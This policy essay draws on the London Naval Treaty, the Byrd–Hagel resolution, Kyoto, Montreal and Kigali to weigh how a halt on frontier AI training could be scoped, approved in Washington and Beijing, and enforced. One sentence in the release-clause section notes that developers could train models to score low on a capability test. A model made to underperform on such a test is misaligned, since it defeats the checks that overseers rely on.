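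Another problem, Cranston said, was that both countries had rushed new weapons programmes during the talks to get ahead of any standstill. AI developers could do the same by starting their largest training runs before an agreement took effect.

### The escalator article of 1930

The diplomats who negotiated the London Naval Treaty of 1930 had to deal with rivals outside the limits from the start. In Part III, the United States, Britain and Japan limited their cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy joined other parts but not that one, and Britain worried about what they might build.

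Article 21, known as the escalator clause, allowed for this. According to the text in the National Library of New Zealand, a party that believed an outside power's new ships materially affected its national security had to tell the other parties how much it would add to its own fleet, in which categories and why. It could then build the extra ships, and the others could expand their fleets proportionately in the same categories.

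This release clause was more flexible than the one in the American test law of 1992, under which a single foreign test lifts the whole ban. A country could respond to an outsider without leaving the treaty, and its partners kept their relative positions. Britain used the clause in 1936, the treaty's last year, to keep old destroyers it would otherwise have had to scrap. The clause was also easy to abuse, because each party judged for itself whether its security was at risk.

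An AI agreement could include a clause letting a halted developer resume once an unbound rival came within two months of its level. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and the rival keeps its normal pace. The clause takes effect after four months, and if the leader then trains at the same speed as the rival, it keeps a two-month lead. Without the clause, a nine-month halt would leave it three months behind. A government might find a possible loss of four months much easier to defend than one of nine.

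The calculation assumes that everyone knows immediately how good the rival's models are. A cruiser takes years to build in a shipyard that other countries can watch, but a new AI model can stay secret for weeks. If the leader's government learned of the rival's progress two months late, the leader would have no lead left when it restarted. A clause that requires proof would have to take effect earlier, perhaps when the rival was still four months behind, and the halt would last only two months.

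Proportionate increases would also be harder to define, because a developer cannot promise how capable a model will be, whereas a government that permits a navy another 10,000 tons of destroyers knows roughly what it will get. Computing power is probably the nearest equivalent to tonnage. The clause could allow the halted company one training run of a stated size, and give developers in the other member states a run of the same size.

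## The Senate on the Kyoto and Montreal protocols

China's growth helped to end two arms agreements that did not bind it, but only long after the Senate had approved them. Senators objected to China's exemption from the Kyoto Protocol before negotiators had finished the treaty. In July 1997 they voted 95 to 0 against any climate agreement that limited American emissions but not those of developing countries, and President Clinton never sent them the protocol. Yet in 1988 the Senate had unanimously approved the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which gave developing countries ten more years to comply than the United States. That treaty cost little to carry out and protected Americans from cancer.

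### The Byrd–Hagel resolution

In 1992 the United States joined a United Nations convention that set voluntary goals for limiting greenhouse gas emissions. Most countries did too little to meet them. In Berlin in 1995, the members agreed to negotiate binding limits, but only for developed countries. China, India, Mexico, Brazil and South Korea were exempt.

Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska, wrote a resolution against this plan. The U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997) advised the president not to sign any climate agreement that would

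- set new limits for developed countries, unless it also set "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries "within the same compliance period"
- seriously harm the American economy.

An agreement therefore had to pass both tests. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997) records 95 votes in favour of the resolution, none against and five senators not voting. The resolution was not binding, but a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present.

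The debate, printed in the Congressional Record's *Expressing Sense of Senate Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997), was largely about China. Hagel said that China would overtake the United States as the largest emitter by 2015, which it did around 2006. Byrd expected coal use to grow by 111 percent in China between 1995 and 2015, compared with 22 percent in the United States. He complained that developing countries had received "a free pass" in Berlin and would draw away American industries.

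Hagel quoted a draft study for the Energy Department that supported this fear. It concluded that limits on six heavy industries, including steel, aluminium and cement, would mainly move output, jobs and emissions to countries outside the agreement. The United States would lose factories without much benefit to the climate. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, estimated the loss at 1.25 to 1.5 million jobs. Senators had no official figure to compare with these estimates, because the administration had abandoned its own economic model the week before.

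The senators voted unanimously but disagreed widely. Byrd believed the climate was changing and wanted a treaty. He said China's first commitments could be modest and should allow for its level of development. John Kerry, a Massachusetts Democrat who also voted for the resolution, thought a country acting in good faith could take several years longer than the United States to reach a target. Hagel doubted there was a problem to solve. He also opposed emissions trading, which would have lowered the cost by letting companies pay for cheaper reductions elsewhere. Kerry said some of the resolution's sponsors did not want any treaty.

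So Byrd was sincere in demanding Chinese limits, and a treaty that included them might have won his vote. Hagel would probably have found other reasons to refuse. It is similarly hard to tell whether limits on China would change Trump's answer to the call for an AI slowdown, since he complained about China but also called the danger a hoax.

### Why Clinton signed Kyoto but never submitted it

Negotiators finished the Kyoto Protocol in December 1997. The United States accepted a target of 7 percent below its 1990 emissions, averaged over 2008 to 2012. According to *Global Climate Change Treaty* (Fletcher, 1998), that meant emissions 20 to 30 percent lower than they would otherwise have been. The administration thought the actual cuts at home could be much smaller, partly because the protocol gave credit for forests and other things that absorb greenhouse gases.

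Developing countries accepted no limits and pointed out that the Berlin decision had exempted them. A Chinese official had told the American embassy in February that developed countries should first settle their own differences and keep their existing promises. Declassified records published by the National Security Archive (2015) show that the Senate pressed Clinton's negotiators to get more from China and India, while foreign governments thought Washington was already asking for too much. Some American officials suspected that industry lobbies had raised the issue to wreck the talks.

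The administration signed the Kyoto Protocol anyway on November 12, 1998. In his *Statement by Vice President Gore* (1998), Al Gore said that signing imposed no obligations on the United States and that Clinton would not submit the protocol to the Senate without "the meaningful participation of key developing countries". He hoped further talks would secure that participation, but they did not. Congress meanwhile barred the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) from spending money on rules to carry out the protocol.

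President George W. Bush abandoned the Kyoto Protocol in 2001. In the White House's *Text of a Letter from the President to Senators Hagel, Helms, Craig* (2001), he objected that it exempted 80 percent of the world, including China and India, and would seriously harm the US economy. These objections matched the two conditions in the Byrd–Hagel resolution, and he cited the Senate's 95–0 vote for it. The protocol took effect in 2005 without the United States.

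Biniaz points out in *What Happened to Byrd-Hagel?* that the resolution also applied to later climate agreements. President Obama joined the Paris Agreement in 2016 without asking the Senate. Nearly every country, including China, made a pledge under it, but none is legally bound to meet its target. Trump has since withdrawn the United States from the agreement twice. A president could enter an AI agreement the same way, but China would have little reason to expect it to outlast that presidency.

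### Ten more years under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol deals with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. With less ozone, more people get skin cancer and cataracts.

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, reprinted by the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office in 1990, required developed countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs at 1986 levels, then cut it to 20 percent below those levels from 1993 and 50 percent below them from 1998. A developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could delay each step by ten years and increase its use up to that limit in the meantime.

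China and India had argued that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people were responsible for over 90 percent of its CFCs. The Senate accepted the Montreal Protocol's unequal schedule 83 to 0 on March 14, 1988, according to Voteview's *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 467*.

Read literally, the first Byrd–Hagel test would have ruled out the Montreal Protocol, which did not require developing countries to make cuts in the same period as the United States. But Montreal set a ceiling for them from the start and a date for their first cuts, and Kyoto did neither. Developing countries also used few CFCs at the time, so delaying their cuts did less damage than exempting China from limits on greenhouse gases.

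In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) argues that the balance of costs and benefits to Americans mattered most. He compares the EPA's estimates for Montreal with figures for Kyoto based on the work of the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. The Montreal figures are in billions of 1985 dollars and the Kyoto figures in billions of 1990 dollars.

| For the United States | Montreal | Kyoto |
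|---|---|---|
| Cost of complying | 21 | 325 |
| Benefit if the other parties comply too | 3,575 | 12 |
| Benefit if only the United States complies | 1,373 | About 0 |

On these numbers, Montreal returned about $170 for every dollar spent, and Kyoto returned less than four cents. The United States would have gained from the Montreal cuts even if no other country had made them, so giving China and India extra years could not make the treaty a bad deal. The benefits were mostly lives saved. The EPA projected more than five million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165 without controls, and about 200,000 if the world halved its use of CFCs.

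American cuts alone would have delayed ozone loss by several decades, but growing use of ozone-depleting chemicals in other countries would eventually have cancelled nearly all of the gain. Without controls, the EPA expected the ozone layer to shrink by 15.7 percent by 2050. American cuts alone would have reduced that loss to 10.4 percent, and the full agreement to 1.9 percent. By 2100, however, the loss would have been 49 percent with American cuts alone and 50 percent with no cuts.

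The precise figures deserve some suspicion. The EPA favoured strict controls, and its estimate depends on how much value it gave to lives saved more than a century later. The Kyoto estimate is even less certain. Nordhaus and Boyer published it in 2000, three years after the Senate's vote, and estimated that the cost could range from $91 billion to $852 billion, depending on how freely countries could trade emission permits. Economists who give more weight to future generations find larger benefits from cutting emissions. When Sunstein published a version of the article in 2008, Daniel Magraw replied that it played down important differences between the two problems and relied too much on cost-benefit analysis.

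Sunstein argues that senators had a rough sense of who would pay and who would gain, not that they did these sums, and the debates support him. Within the Reagan administration, formal analysis also had a direct effect. The EPA wanted strict controls and the budget office opposed them. Their dispute lasted until the president's Council of Economic Advisers found that preventing skin cancer deaths was worth far more than the controls would cost.

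### DuPont and the trade limits

American chemical companies fought the first CFC rules. In the 1970s an executive at DuPont, the world's largest producer, told senators that the link between CFCs and ozone loss was "purely speculative". The public was more easily convinced, and Americans cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half. In 1978 the government banned CFCs in most sprays.

In 1986 DuPont changed its position and came out in favour of an international freeze on CFCs. It later promised to phase them out. Scientists had found a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and the company was making progress on safer substitutes. Sunstein thinks public relations played a part, since CFCs were not especially profitable, but also that American producers expected to beat foreign competitors in the market for substitutes, which a treaty would create. DuPont wanted as many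 countries as possible to join so that production would not move abroad.

The protocol dealt with that danger by limiting trade with countries that stayed out. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the protocol taking effect. They would then draw up a list of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, and each member would ban those imports too unless it formally objected to the list. From 1993, developing members could not export CFCs to non-members. Other members still could, but they could no longer subtract those exports when calculating their own consumption, so each ton exported to a non-member counted toward their consumption limit.

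The Montreal Protocol's trade rules made staying out more expensive as more countries joined. A non-member could avoid the import bans by showing that it obeyed the same limits as members, so the protocol penalised high CFC use more than refusing to sign. Developing countries also received money from a fund that began at $400 million. Kyoto had no comparable trade limits.

The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after at least 11 countries accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of the controlled chemicals had ratified it, as Reagan noted when he signed the ratification papers (Reagan Library, 1988). He had told the Senate that the protocol could not take effect without American ratification and that an early decision would encourage other countries (Reagan, 1987). Because the rule counted consumption, a small country could not block the protocol on its own, whereas any of 44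 countries can block the nuclear test ban.

### The Kigali Amendment and China's status

Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016, in Kigali, Rwanda, the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to phase these down as well. The United States and other developed countries must cut HFC use by 85 percent by 2036. China does not have to make its first cut until 2029 and has until 2045 to reach 80 percent. India and some other hot countries have until 2047.

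The Senate approved the amendment by 69 votes to 27 in September 2022, Daly reports in *Senate ratifies international climate deal on refrigerants*. Arkansas Online's *US ratifies global phase out of HFCs* describes the support as broadly bipartisan. Although the treaty limited greenhouse gases and gave China an extra decade, it won five more votes than the 64 it needed.

Ratifying the Kigali Amendment cost the United States little because Congress had already passed a law in 2020 to cut HFCs by 85 percent over 15 years. EcoWatch's *U.S. Ratifies First Climate Treaty in 30 Years* therefore calls ratification largely symbolic. The United States had likewise banned most CFC sprays in 1978, nine years before the Montreal Protocol. The protocol required further cuts, but the country had already made the easiest ones.

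Senators still objected to China's classification as a developing country. Before the final vote they added, by 96 to 0, a declaration that China is not one and that international organisations should not treat it as one. They also told the secretary of state to propose removing China from the protocol's list of developing countries. The declaration could not change China's schedule without other members' consent. Like the Jackson amendment to SALT I, it let senators accept unequal terms while demanding better ones in future.

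### What voters think about who else is bound

Survey experiments suggest that the public also cares about participation, though perhaps less strictly than the Byrd–Hagel resolution did. For *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design*, Bechtel and Scheve (2013) surveyed several thousand people in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. They showed each person pairs of imaginary climate agreements whose terms varied independently and at random, including the cost to households, the number of countries taking part and the penalty for breaking the rules. This let them estimate the effect of each term.

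Support rose with the number of participating countries and fell with cost. People also preferred agreements that shared the cost on a fair basis, such as each country's emissions, and that imposed a small penalty on countries that missed their targets. These effects were similar in all four countries.

Tingley and Tomz (2014) studied opinion in the United States and 25 other countries in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*. They found little enthusiasm for strict reciprocity, in which a country restrains its use of fossil fuels only if others do the same. People were more willing to punish polluters through economic sanctions or public criticism, especially when the polluter was violating a treaty.

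The two findings are compatible, because someone can prefer a treaty with 160 members to one with 20 and still think their own country should cut emissions if the others refuse. The results of both studies also support a treaty like Montreal, with wide membership and penalties for non-compliance. But voters may be less generous about AI, where a rival's progress looks like a military threat. A survey of the general public also cannot capture what senators heard in 1997 from unions, farmers and manufacturers who expected to bear the cost.

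### Where a halt on one AI developer would fit

A developer-specific halt would resemble Kyoto in its cost. Under Montreal, companies had to replace one product with another, and DuPont expected to sell the replacement. A halted AI company would have no new model to sell while its competitors caught up. The leading companies that supported a slowdown in September 2026 wanted it to cover their competitors too, much as DuPont wanted wide membership in the treaty. They would have far less reason to support a rule that stopped only one of them.

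Exempting Chinese developers from a halt would also matter more than exempting developing countries did under Montreal. Developing countries used few CFCs in 1987, but Chinese AI developers are only three to eight months behind American ones. Growing CFC use elsewhere would have cancelled the benefit of American cuts. Similarly, if American companies alone stopped training, a Chinese company could soon build an equally dangerous model, so the halt would delay such a model by months instead of decades.

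The benefit to Americans is the hardest part to compare. Reagan's economists could multiply expected cancer deaths by a value for each life, but nobody has a reliable estimate of the deaths an AI halt would prevent. Senators who believed Amodei's warnings might think even a short delay was worth the cost, while those who agreed with Trump would see a large cost and no benefit. A serious accident that harmed Americans could change more votes than a concession from Beijing, as the ozone hole helped change DuPont's position.

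A shared rule would have one advantage over Kyoto, because Chinese developers would have to stop at the same trigger. Byrd might have accepted that as a specific commitment, but it would not be scheduled, since nobody could say when a Chinese model would reach the trigger. An agreement could add a date, as Montreal did. For example, every other developer might have to stop when it reached the trigger or six months after the leader stopped, whichever came first. At the normal pace of progress, a Chinese company three months behind would draw level with the Americans and stop after three months, while one eight months behind would stop after six, still two months short. Senators would know the deadline for Chinese developers to stop, but Beijing might object to stopping while it was still behind.

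Montreal's trade limits would be harder to copy for AI. Members could bar outside developers from selling AI services in their markets, but an import ban would not stop people from downloading open-weight models. Members could also withhold advanced chips, although Washington already restricts chip sales to China and so has less left to threaten. These limits would at least be narrower than the threat to throttle trade with China that Goldstein and Salib propose, and cheaper for the United States to carry out. As under Montreal, a country outside the agreement could avoid them by proving that its developers obeyed the same halt.

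## How the scope of a halt changes its chances of approval

The US Senate accepted the Montreal Protocol and opposed Kyoto partly because of which other countries had to act, and when. The scope of an AI halt would matter in the same way. A halt on one company needs the fewest approvals, perhaps only Washington's, but puts nearly all of the burden on a single country. A worldwide halt spreads the burden more evenly but needs the consent of many more governments. A short halt on American and Chinese developers together needs fewer approvals than a worldwide halt and spreads the burden more evenly than a halt on one company, if Beijing is willing to stop while it is behind.

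### Approval in Washington

Of the five ways the United States could commit itself to a halt, the hardest is a treaty, which needs 67 Senate votes if all 100 senators take part. Even if the Senate approved one, officials might be unable to stop a company from training, because many treaties do not bind private firms until Congress passes a law to carry them out. Scher and colleagues give the example of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Congress applied to American companies through a separate act in 1998. The House of Representatives would therefore probably have a say too.

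An agreement approved by both houses of Congress needs only a simple majority in each, although the Senate normally requires 60 votes to end debate. Nixon used this route for the SALT I missile freeze, and presidents often use it for trade agreements.

A president can also make an executive agreement alone, but section 33 of the Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 requires a treaty or a further act of Congress before officials can oblige the United States to limit its armed forces or armaments in a militarily significant way. That is why Nixon needed Congress to vote on SALT I. It is unclear whether the law would cover an AI model. A chatbot is not an armament in the ordinary sense, but the NSA has reportedly used Anthropic's Mythos model to design cyberattacks, and a senator could argue that a ban on training its successor limits a weapon.

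A political pledge avoids that law because it creates no legal obligation. President Biden and Xi Jinping made one in Lima in November 2024, when they agreed that humans, not AI systems, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. But pledges do not always last. In 2018, without asking Congress, Trump left the Iran nuclear deal, which Obama had made as a political commitment.

The last route is a domestic law, such as the one that halted nuclear tests in 1992. It needs no foreign partner, it can bind a company directly, and Congress can write conditions about China into it. But the president can veto it. Without a new law, the government would have to rely on powers like the export controls of June 2026, which did not cover training.

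Treaties are also slow to approve. The Senate took more than two years to approve the Biological Weapons Convention, longer than a nine-month halt would last. Congress would therefore have to approve the rule before any model crossed the trigger, without knowing for certain which company would stop first, although senators would assume it would be an American one.

### Approval in Beijing

China's formal procedure looks easier. The foreign ministry and the State Council prepare a treaty, and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides by majority vote whether to ratify it. The committee has about 170 members and usually meets every two months. A 1990 law requires its vote on political treaties and on those that conflict with existing Chinese laws. The State Council can approve many lesser agreements itself.

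The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress does not reject treaties that the party leadership wants. Xi and the few other men on the party's top committee could also order a halt without a treaty, and unlike an American president, they would not need to persuade a hostile minority.

This makes a Chinese promise quick to obtain, but ratification is a weak sign of how firmly China will keep it. The leadership can also delay by signing an agreement without ratifying it. China signed the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996 and has still not ratified it. If an AI agreement took effect only when both countries had ratified it, each could sign and then wait for the other to ratify first.

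### Four scopes compared

The table compares four versions of a nine-month halt, using the earlier example in which American companies lead by six months and both countries' developers advance at the same speed. It assumes that an American model crosses the trigger first. If a Chinese model crossed it first, Beijing would have the objections that the table attributes to Washington.

| Who must stop | Who stops first | American lead after nine months | Likely objectors | States that must agree | Probable legal route |
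|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer that crossed the trigger | That company | None if Chinese developers stop at the same trigger; China three months ahead if they do not | The company, its investors and senators worried about China | One, or two if Chinese developers must stop at the trigger | An American law, or a pledge if China takes part |
| All developers in its country | Every American frontier developer, on one day | China three months ahead | All the American companies, the Pentagon and most senators | One | An American law |
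| All American and Chinese developers | Nobody, since both countries stop together | Six months | Beijing, and companies in both countries | Two | A pledge for a short halt; a treaty or a vote of both houses for a long one |
| All developers worldwide | Nobody, if every state joins in time | Six months | Beijing, and states building their own AI industries | The United States, China and every state with many AI chips | A treaty, with new laws in each member state |

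The first two rows differ less than they seem to, because OpenAI and Google would soon reach an ordinary capability trigger too. An order that named only one company would reduce the country's lead only slightly, but it would also improve safety very little, because a competitor would soon train an equally dangerous model.

A wide halt stops more training in total. Stopping one company for nine months loses nine company-months of frontier training, and stopping the three leading American companies loses 27. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student's essay that was runner-up for a prize, puts the number of organisations at the frontier in the two countries at about two dozen. Stopping all of them would lose around 216 company-months, but no government would fall behind another. Under the narrow rule, America would lose its entire lead.

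Needing fewer consents, however, improves a halt's chances. If ten states each had a 90 percent chance of agreeing, and each decided independently, the chance that all ten would agree is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. For two such states it is 81 percent. In practice their decisions would not be independent. Most governments would find it easier to join a halt that the United States and China had already accepted, and nearly impossible to make one work if either refused. US and Chinese consent is therefore the most important, and by far the hardest to get.

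That favours a halt by the two countries together, at least for a short time. The China Focus essay argues that such a rule is unusually practical now because governments could summon the heads of some twenty laboratories by name, whereas American export controls in 2019 had to cover about 50,000 exporters. The essay expects the rule to become less practical as companies build commercial networks abroad and publish more powerful open-weight models.

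Its argument is about enforcement, though, and two governments that could easily control their laboratories may still not want to. A deal between only two countries would also stop working once a developer elsewhere caught up, which Scher and colleagues estimate would take perhaps a couple of years. That is too soon for a halt meant to last decades, but a nine-month halt would end well before then.

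### A draft agreement for a worldwide halt

The draft by Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, shows what states would have to accept under the widest scope. Any state could join, but the United States and China would run the agreement. They would be the first members of an Executive Council, which would decide by consensus, so each could veto the other's proposals. They could add other countries to the council. A technical body under the council would track chips, training and research.

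The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations and limits further training of existing models, many of which are already above that threshold, to 10^23. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be physically present to approve any run above 10^22, so a Chinese official could block a medium-sized American one. Anyone who owns more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025, would have to keep them in declared sites. States would have 120 days to find and register these chips, and would also have to ban research that makes AI more capable or training more efficient.

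Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit models by what they can do, but they chose to limit computing power because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. This is a serious problem for a developer-specific halt, because its capability trigger works only after a company has built the dangerous model. A limit on computing power can stop training before that point, but it also stops many companies whose models would have been harmless.

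The draft acknowledges that the political will for a full halt does not exist, so it includes a hypothetical six-stage path. In the first stage, the two countries would renounce certain uses of AI, promise not to be the first to use it for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and start to track chips. They would then set up secure channels, exchange confidential annual reports on their most important systems, and give notice of very large training runs. They would negotiate limits only in stage three, and the limits would take effect in stage four. The last two stages are for making superintelligence safe and then building it.

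By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed on an incident channel and begun a dialogue, which would fit into the first two stages. Neither had promised to announce its training runs. Announcing them would be a useful test of whether the two countries are ready for limits, since it would slow progress only slightly but require each to reveal something about its leading developers.

States that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and the equipment to make them. If one of them tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and then take what the draft calls Protective Actions. These include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and, as a last resort, bombing data centres. Members would promise not to retaliate against such an attack if it met the agreement's conditions.

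Leaving the draft agreement would be almost as hard as staying out of it. A state would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large groups of chips. The INF Treaty let a country leave on six months' notice and then rebuild its missiles. Senators who value the freedom to withdraw would find the draft much harder to accept than any arms agreement they have approved.

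The agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", according to the paper that proposes it. A worldwide halt preserves that lead in the table mainly because the table covers a shorter period. After nine months, the best American models would still be about six months ahead of the best Chinese ones. Over decades, that advantage would matter less and less, and American companies could not use their larger supply of chips to train models above the common limit.

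### The case against AI treaties

In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) argue that the risk of losing its lead is reason enough for the United States to refuse new limits on its AI industry. They say other nations would use such limits to catch up or race ahead. McBride works at the Oxford Internet Institute and Thierer at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. They favour dialogue on safety but think a binding agreement would be foolish.

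They also doubt that illiberal states would keep their word, and say that states cheat when their security is threatened. The Soviet germ weapons programme supports this view. But the Soviet Union complied with the INF Treaty, destroying the missiles it covered while inspectors watched. An authoritarian government can comply with a treaty that serves its interests and gives others a good chance of catching it cheating.

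The strongest objection to the draft is their argument that checking an AI system would require deep access to models, data and private code, which companies and governments are very unlikely to grant. Scher and colleagues would indeed require a report with all the training code and data for every run above the lower limit, though inspectors could not take any data away. But Scher and colleagues think much of the remaining work can rely on finding chips, which is less intrusive.

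The draft is also weak on surprise inspections. A country could request one at a suspicious site, but the Executive Council would have to approve it by consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. Each country would still have its own intelligence agencies, and a refusal would itself look suspicious, but this would do little to reassure a senator who already distrusted Beijing.

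McBride and Thierer also argue that countries with different values cannot agree on what makes a model safe or aligned. That is a good argument against a treaty on how models should behave, but a weaker one against a limit on computing power, since American and Chinese inspectors can count chips without agreeing about free speech. A capability trigger falls between the two, because the countries would have to agree that a certain level of hacking skill is dangerous, but not on the values a model should have.

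Their warning about rivals catching up is most convincing when only one country stops. It is weaker against a simultaneous halt, in which the rival has to stop as well, though the leader would still need to be able to tell that it has. The warning also dates from January 2025, when they considered AI unlikely to create new threats from weapons of mass destruction. The US government has since restricted two American companies' models because of the models' hacking ability, so officials can no longer easily dismiss the danger, whatever they think of treaties.

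### Terms for a narrow halt

A government that rejects a worldwide ban might still accept a halt on one developer if the terms limited what the country could lose.

The simplest such term is a fixed end date. If a country leads by *G* months and wants to keep at least *m* months of that lead, the formula for the remaining lead gives the longest halt it can afford as

*H* = (*G* − *m*) / *r*

where *r* is again the rival's speed. The table shows the result for a country that wants to keep two months.

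| Lead at the start | Longest halt if *r* = 1 | Longest halt if *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 month | 2 months |
| 6 months | 4 months | 8 months |
| 8 months | 6 months | 12 months |

Four months might be long enough to fix a security fault or test a model thoroughly, but it is much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei wants. A fixed end date would also let training resume even if the company had not solved the problem. Congress could allow an extension by a new vote, which would at least require those who wanted a longer halt to make the case for it. If a halt lasted until officials declared the model safe, nobody could calculate its cost in advance, and the company would have good reason to fear that officials would never do so.

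One narrow version of a halt would stop the leading developer in each country on the same day, so neither country would have to trust the other to follow later. Suppose Anthropic leads OpenAI by one month, Moonshot by six and DeepSeek by eight. If Anthropic and Moonshot stop, OpenAI and DeepSeek soon take the lead in their countries, and the gap between the countries grows from six months to seven. Neither government would lose much, but OpenAI would reach Anthropic's level within a month. The halt would be easy to accept mainly because it would do so little. To make it useful, the two governments would have to stop the other developers too, or at least apply the trigger to them.

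A simultaneous start also requires verification from the first day, and the agreement would have to cover training runs already in progress. Scher and colleagues allow 120 days for registering chips, which is nearly all of a four-month halt. The two countries would need to register the chips before the halt began, perhaps as part of their current dialogue.

A release clause lets the leader resume training if the rival does not stop or comes too close. The 1992 nuclear test law and the London Naval Treaty both had one. For AI, it would work best against a rival that publishes its model weights. American and British testers measured the hacking ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in the month of its release, and because its weights are open, they can do so again without Moonshot's permission. They could not do the same for a model that Moonshot kept secret. The clause might therefore encourage Chinese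 companies to publish less, unless it also let the leader resume when a rival refused testing.

The clause also has to specify who decides when it applies. If the American president decides alone, Beijing will expect the halt to end as soon as it becomes inconvenient. If both countries have to agree, the clause is worthless to Washington, because China could deny that its companies had caught up. A published test with a fixed threshold would avoid much of this dispute, though developers could train their models to score low on it.

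The most valuable term for the leader is one that makes rivals stop when they reach the same trigger, but it may have no effect if the halt is short. Suppose an American developer leads its Chinese rival by six months, and a four-month halt ends for everyone on the same date. The Chinese developer would still be two months below the trigger when the halt ended, so it would never have to stop. China would gain four months without giving anything up, which would probably make American senators less likely to approve the halt.

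Halting each developer for the same length of time removes that problem. The American company stops immediately and resumes in month four. The Chinese company reaches the trigger in month six, stops, and resumes in month ten. The American lead shrinks to two months at its lowest point but is back to six months by then. The Americans would find out in month six whether China had kept its promise, when they would already be training again.

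Of these combinations, equal terms of a few months each would probably be the easiest for Washington to accept. Beijing would like equal terms less than a common end date, but it could present the rule at home as the same for both countries, and an American company would have to halt first. The Chinese company might still go far past the trigger in a single training run. To reduce that risk, the agreement could borrow from the draft by Scher and colleagues and limit the size of any run by a developer close to the trigger.

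### States without a leading developer

Britain, the members of the European Union and the Gulf states have no company as advanced as Anthropic or Moonshot, so they would lose little from a halt on the leading developer. Their own developers could catch up slightly, and their businesses could keep using existing models. McBride and Thierer suspect that many governments want international rules partly to weaken America's dominance. That may be true of some, but a country with no lead can support a halt simply because an accident abroad could harm it.

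Some foreign states would have no formal vote on a narrow halt but could affect whether it worked. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are building large data centres with American chips. If Washington stopped training only at sites in the United States, a company might try to continue in Abu Dhabi. To prevent that, American law would have to cover the company's training abroad, and Gulf governments would have to allow checks that it had stopped. Britain would have a similar role in any halt on Google, whose AI laboratory, DeepMind, has its headquarters in London.

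Britain could also help with testing, since its AI Security Institute already examines American and Chinese models. But China might not accept a close American ally as a neutral judge. The two countries, China and the United States, would probably each want to run their own tests, with a third country helping to settle disputes.

A worldwide halt would require much more of these states. Under the European Union's AI Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the developer must then assess and reduce the risks. The halt that Scher and colleagues propose would ban training above a tenth of that threshold. Mistral, the leading French developer, would have to stop training large models even though it is well behind the leading American developers. In France, the halt would look more like a rule permanently keeping Europe out of a dangerous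 race than a way to slow that race.

Gulf governments would worry about their investments. They could still use their chips to run existing models, but only under inspection, and not to train competing ones. They would also have little control over the rules. Under the draft, amendments take effect once the Executive Council agrees, so the United States and China could change every other member's obligations without a vote. States outside the council could only make recommendations.

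Scher and colleagues expect most countries to join anyway, because they would come to understand the risks and because members would get security and access to AI for permitted uses. The threat of losing chips would add pressure, particularly on the Gulf states, which depend on American chips. Large democracies might be harder to pressure. An EU agreement that touched on defence could need the approval of all 27 member states, and any of their parliaments could delay it.

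Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China claims it as its own territory and would not let it join a halt agreement as a state. Scher and colleagues propose an arrangement like the one for nuclear inspections, which Taiwan accepts without belonging to the underlying treaty.

### Polls about China and a pause

American voters seem more willing than their government to risk the country's lead in AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, October 2026) reported that 64 percent of adults held that view. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China.

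Other polls have asked people to choose between caution and speed. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach, while two in ten wanted rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. "Careful" is an easy word to support, but voters responded similarly to a harder question. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, by Swartz, reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters in April 2026 wanted stricter rules even if China might take the lead.

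Voters still care about competition with China. Swartz notes that most voters in a 2025 survey also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down. In the Reagan Institute's *U.S. National Survey of Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2026), 75 percent said they were concerned about China developing more advanced AI than the United States. Mentioning the rivalry can also change people's answers. In an older, undated survey, America's New Majority Project found that support for developing AI as fast as possible rose by 14 points, to 33 percent, after people had considered the threat of Chinese leadership, though half still preferred limits.

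Many Americans also think China already has the lead. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 41 percent of women considered China more advanced in AI, while only 7 percent said the United States was. Among men, the figures were 31 and 18 percent. People who believe China is ahead would not see a halt on an American company as giving up a lead, but some might oppose it more strongly because they would expect the United States to fall further behind.

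Support for a halt also depends on the alternative. In *The AI Safety Majority*, a June 2026 survey by the AI Policy Institute, voters preferred a temporary ban on more powerful systems to no regulation by 63 percent to 17, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66 percent to 21. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reported 67 percent support for a pause in 2025, but respondents could only support or oppose it, with no alternative offered. In September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* summarised public opinion as wanting to slow AI development but not stop it. A president could therefore satisfy many voters with compulsory testing, without proposing a halt.

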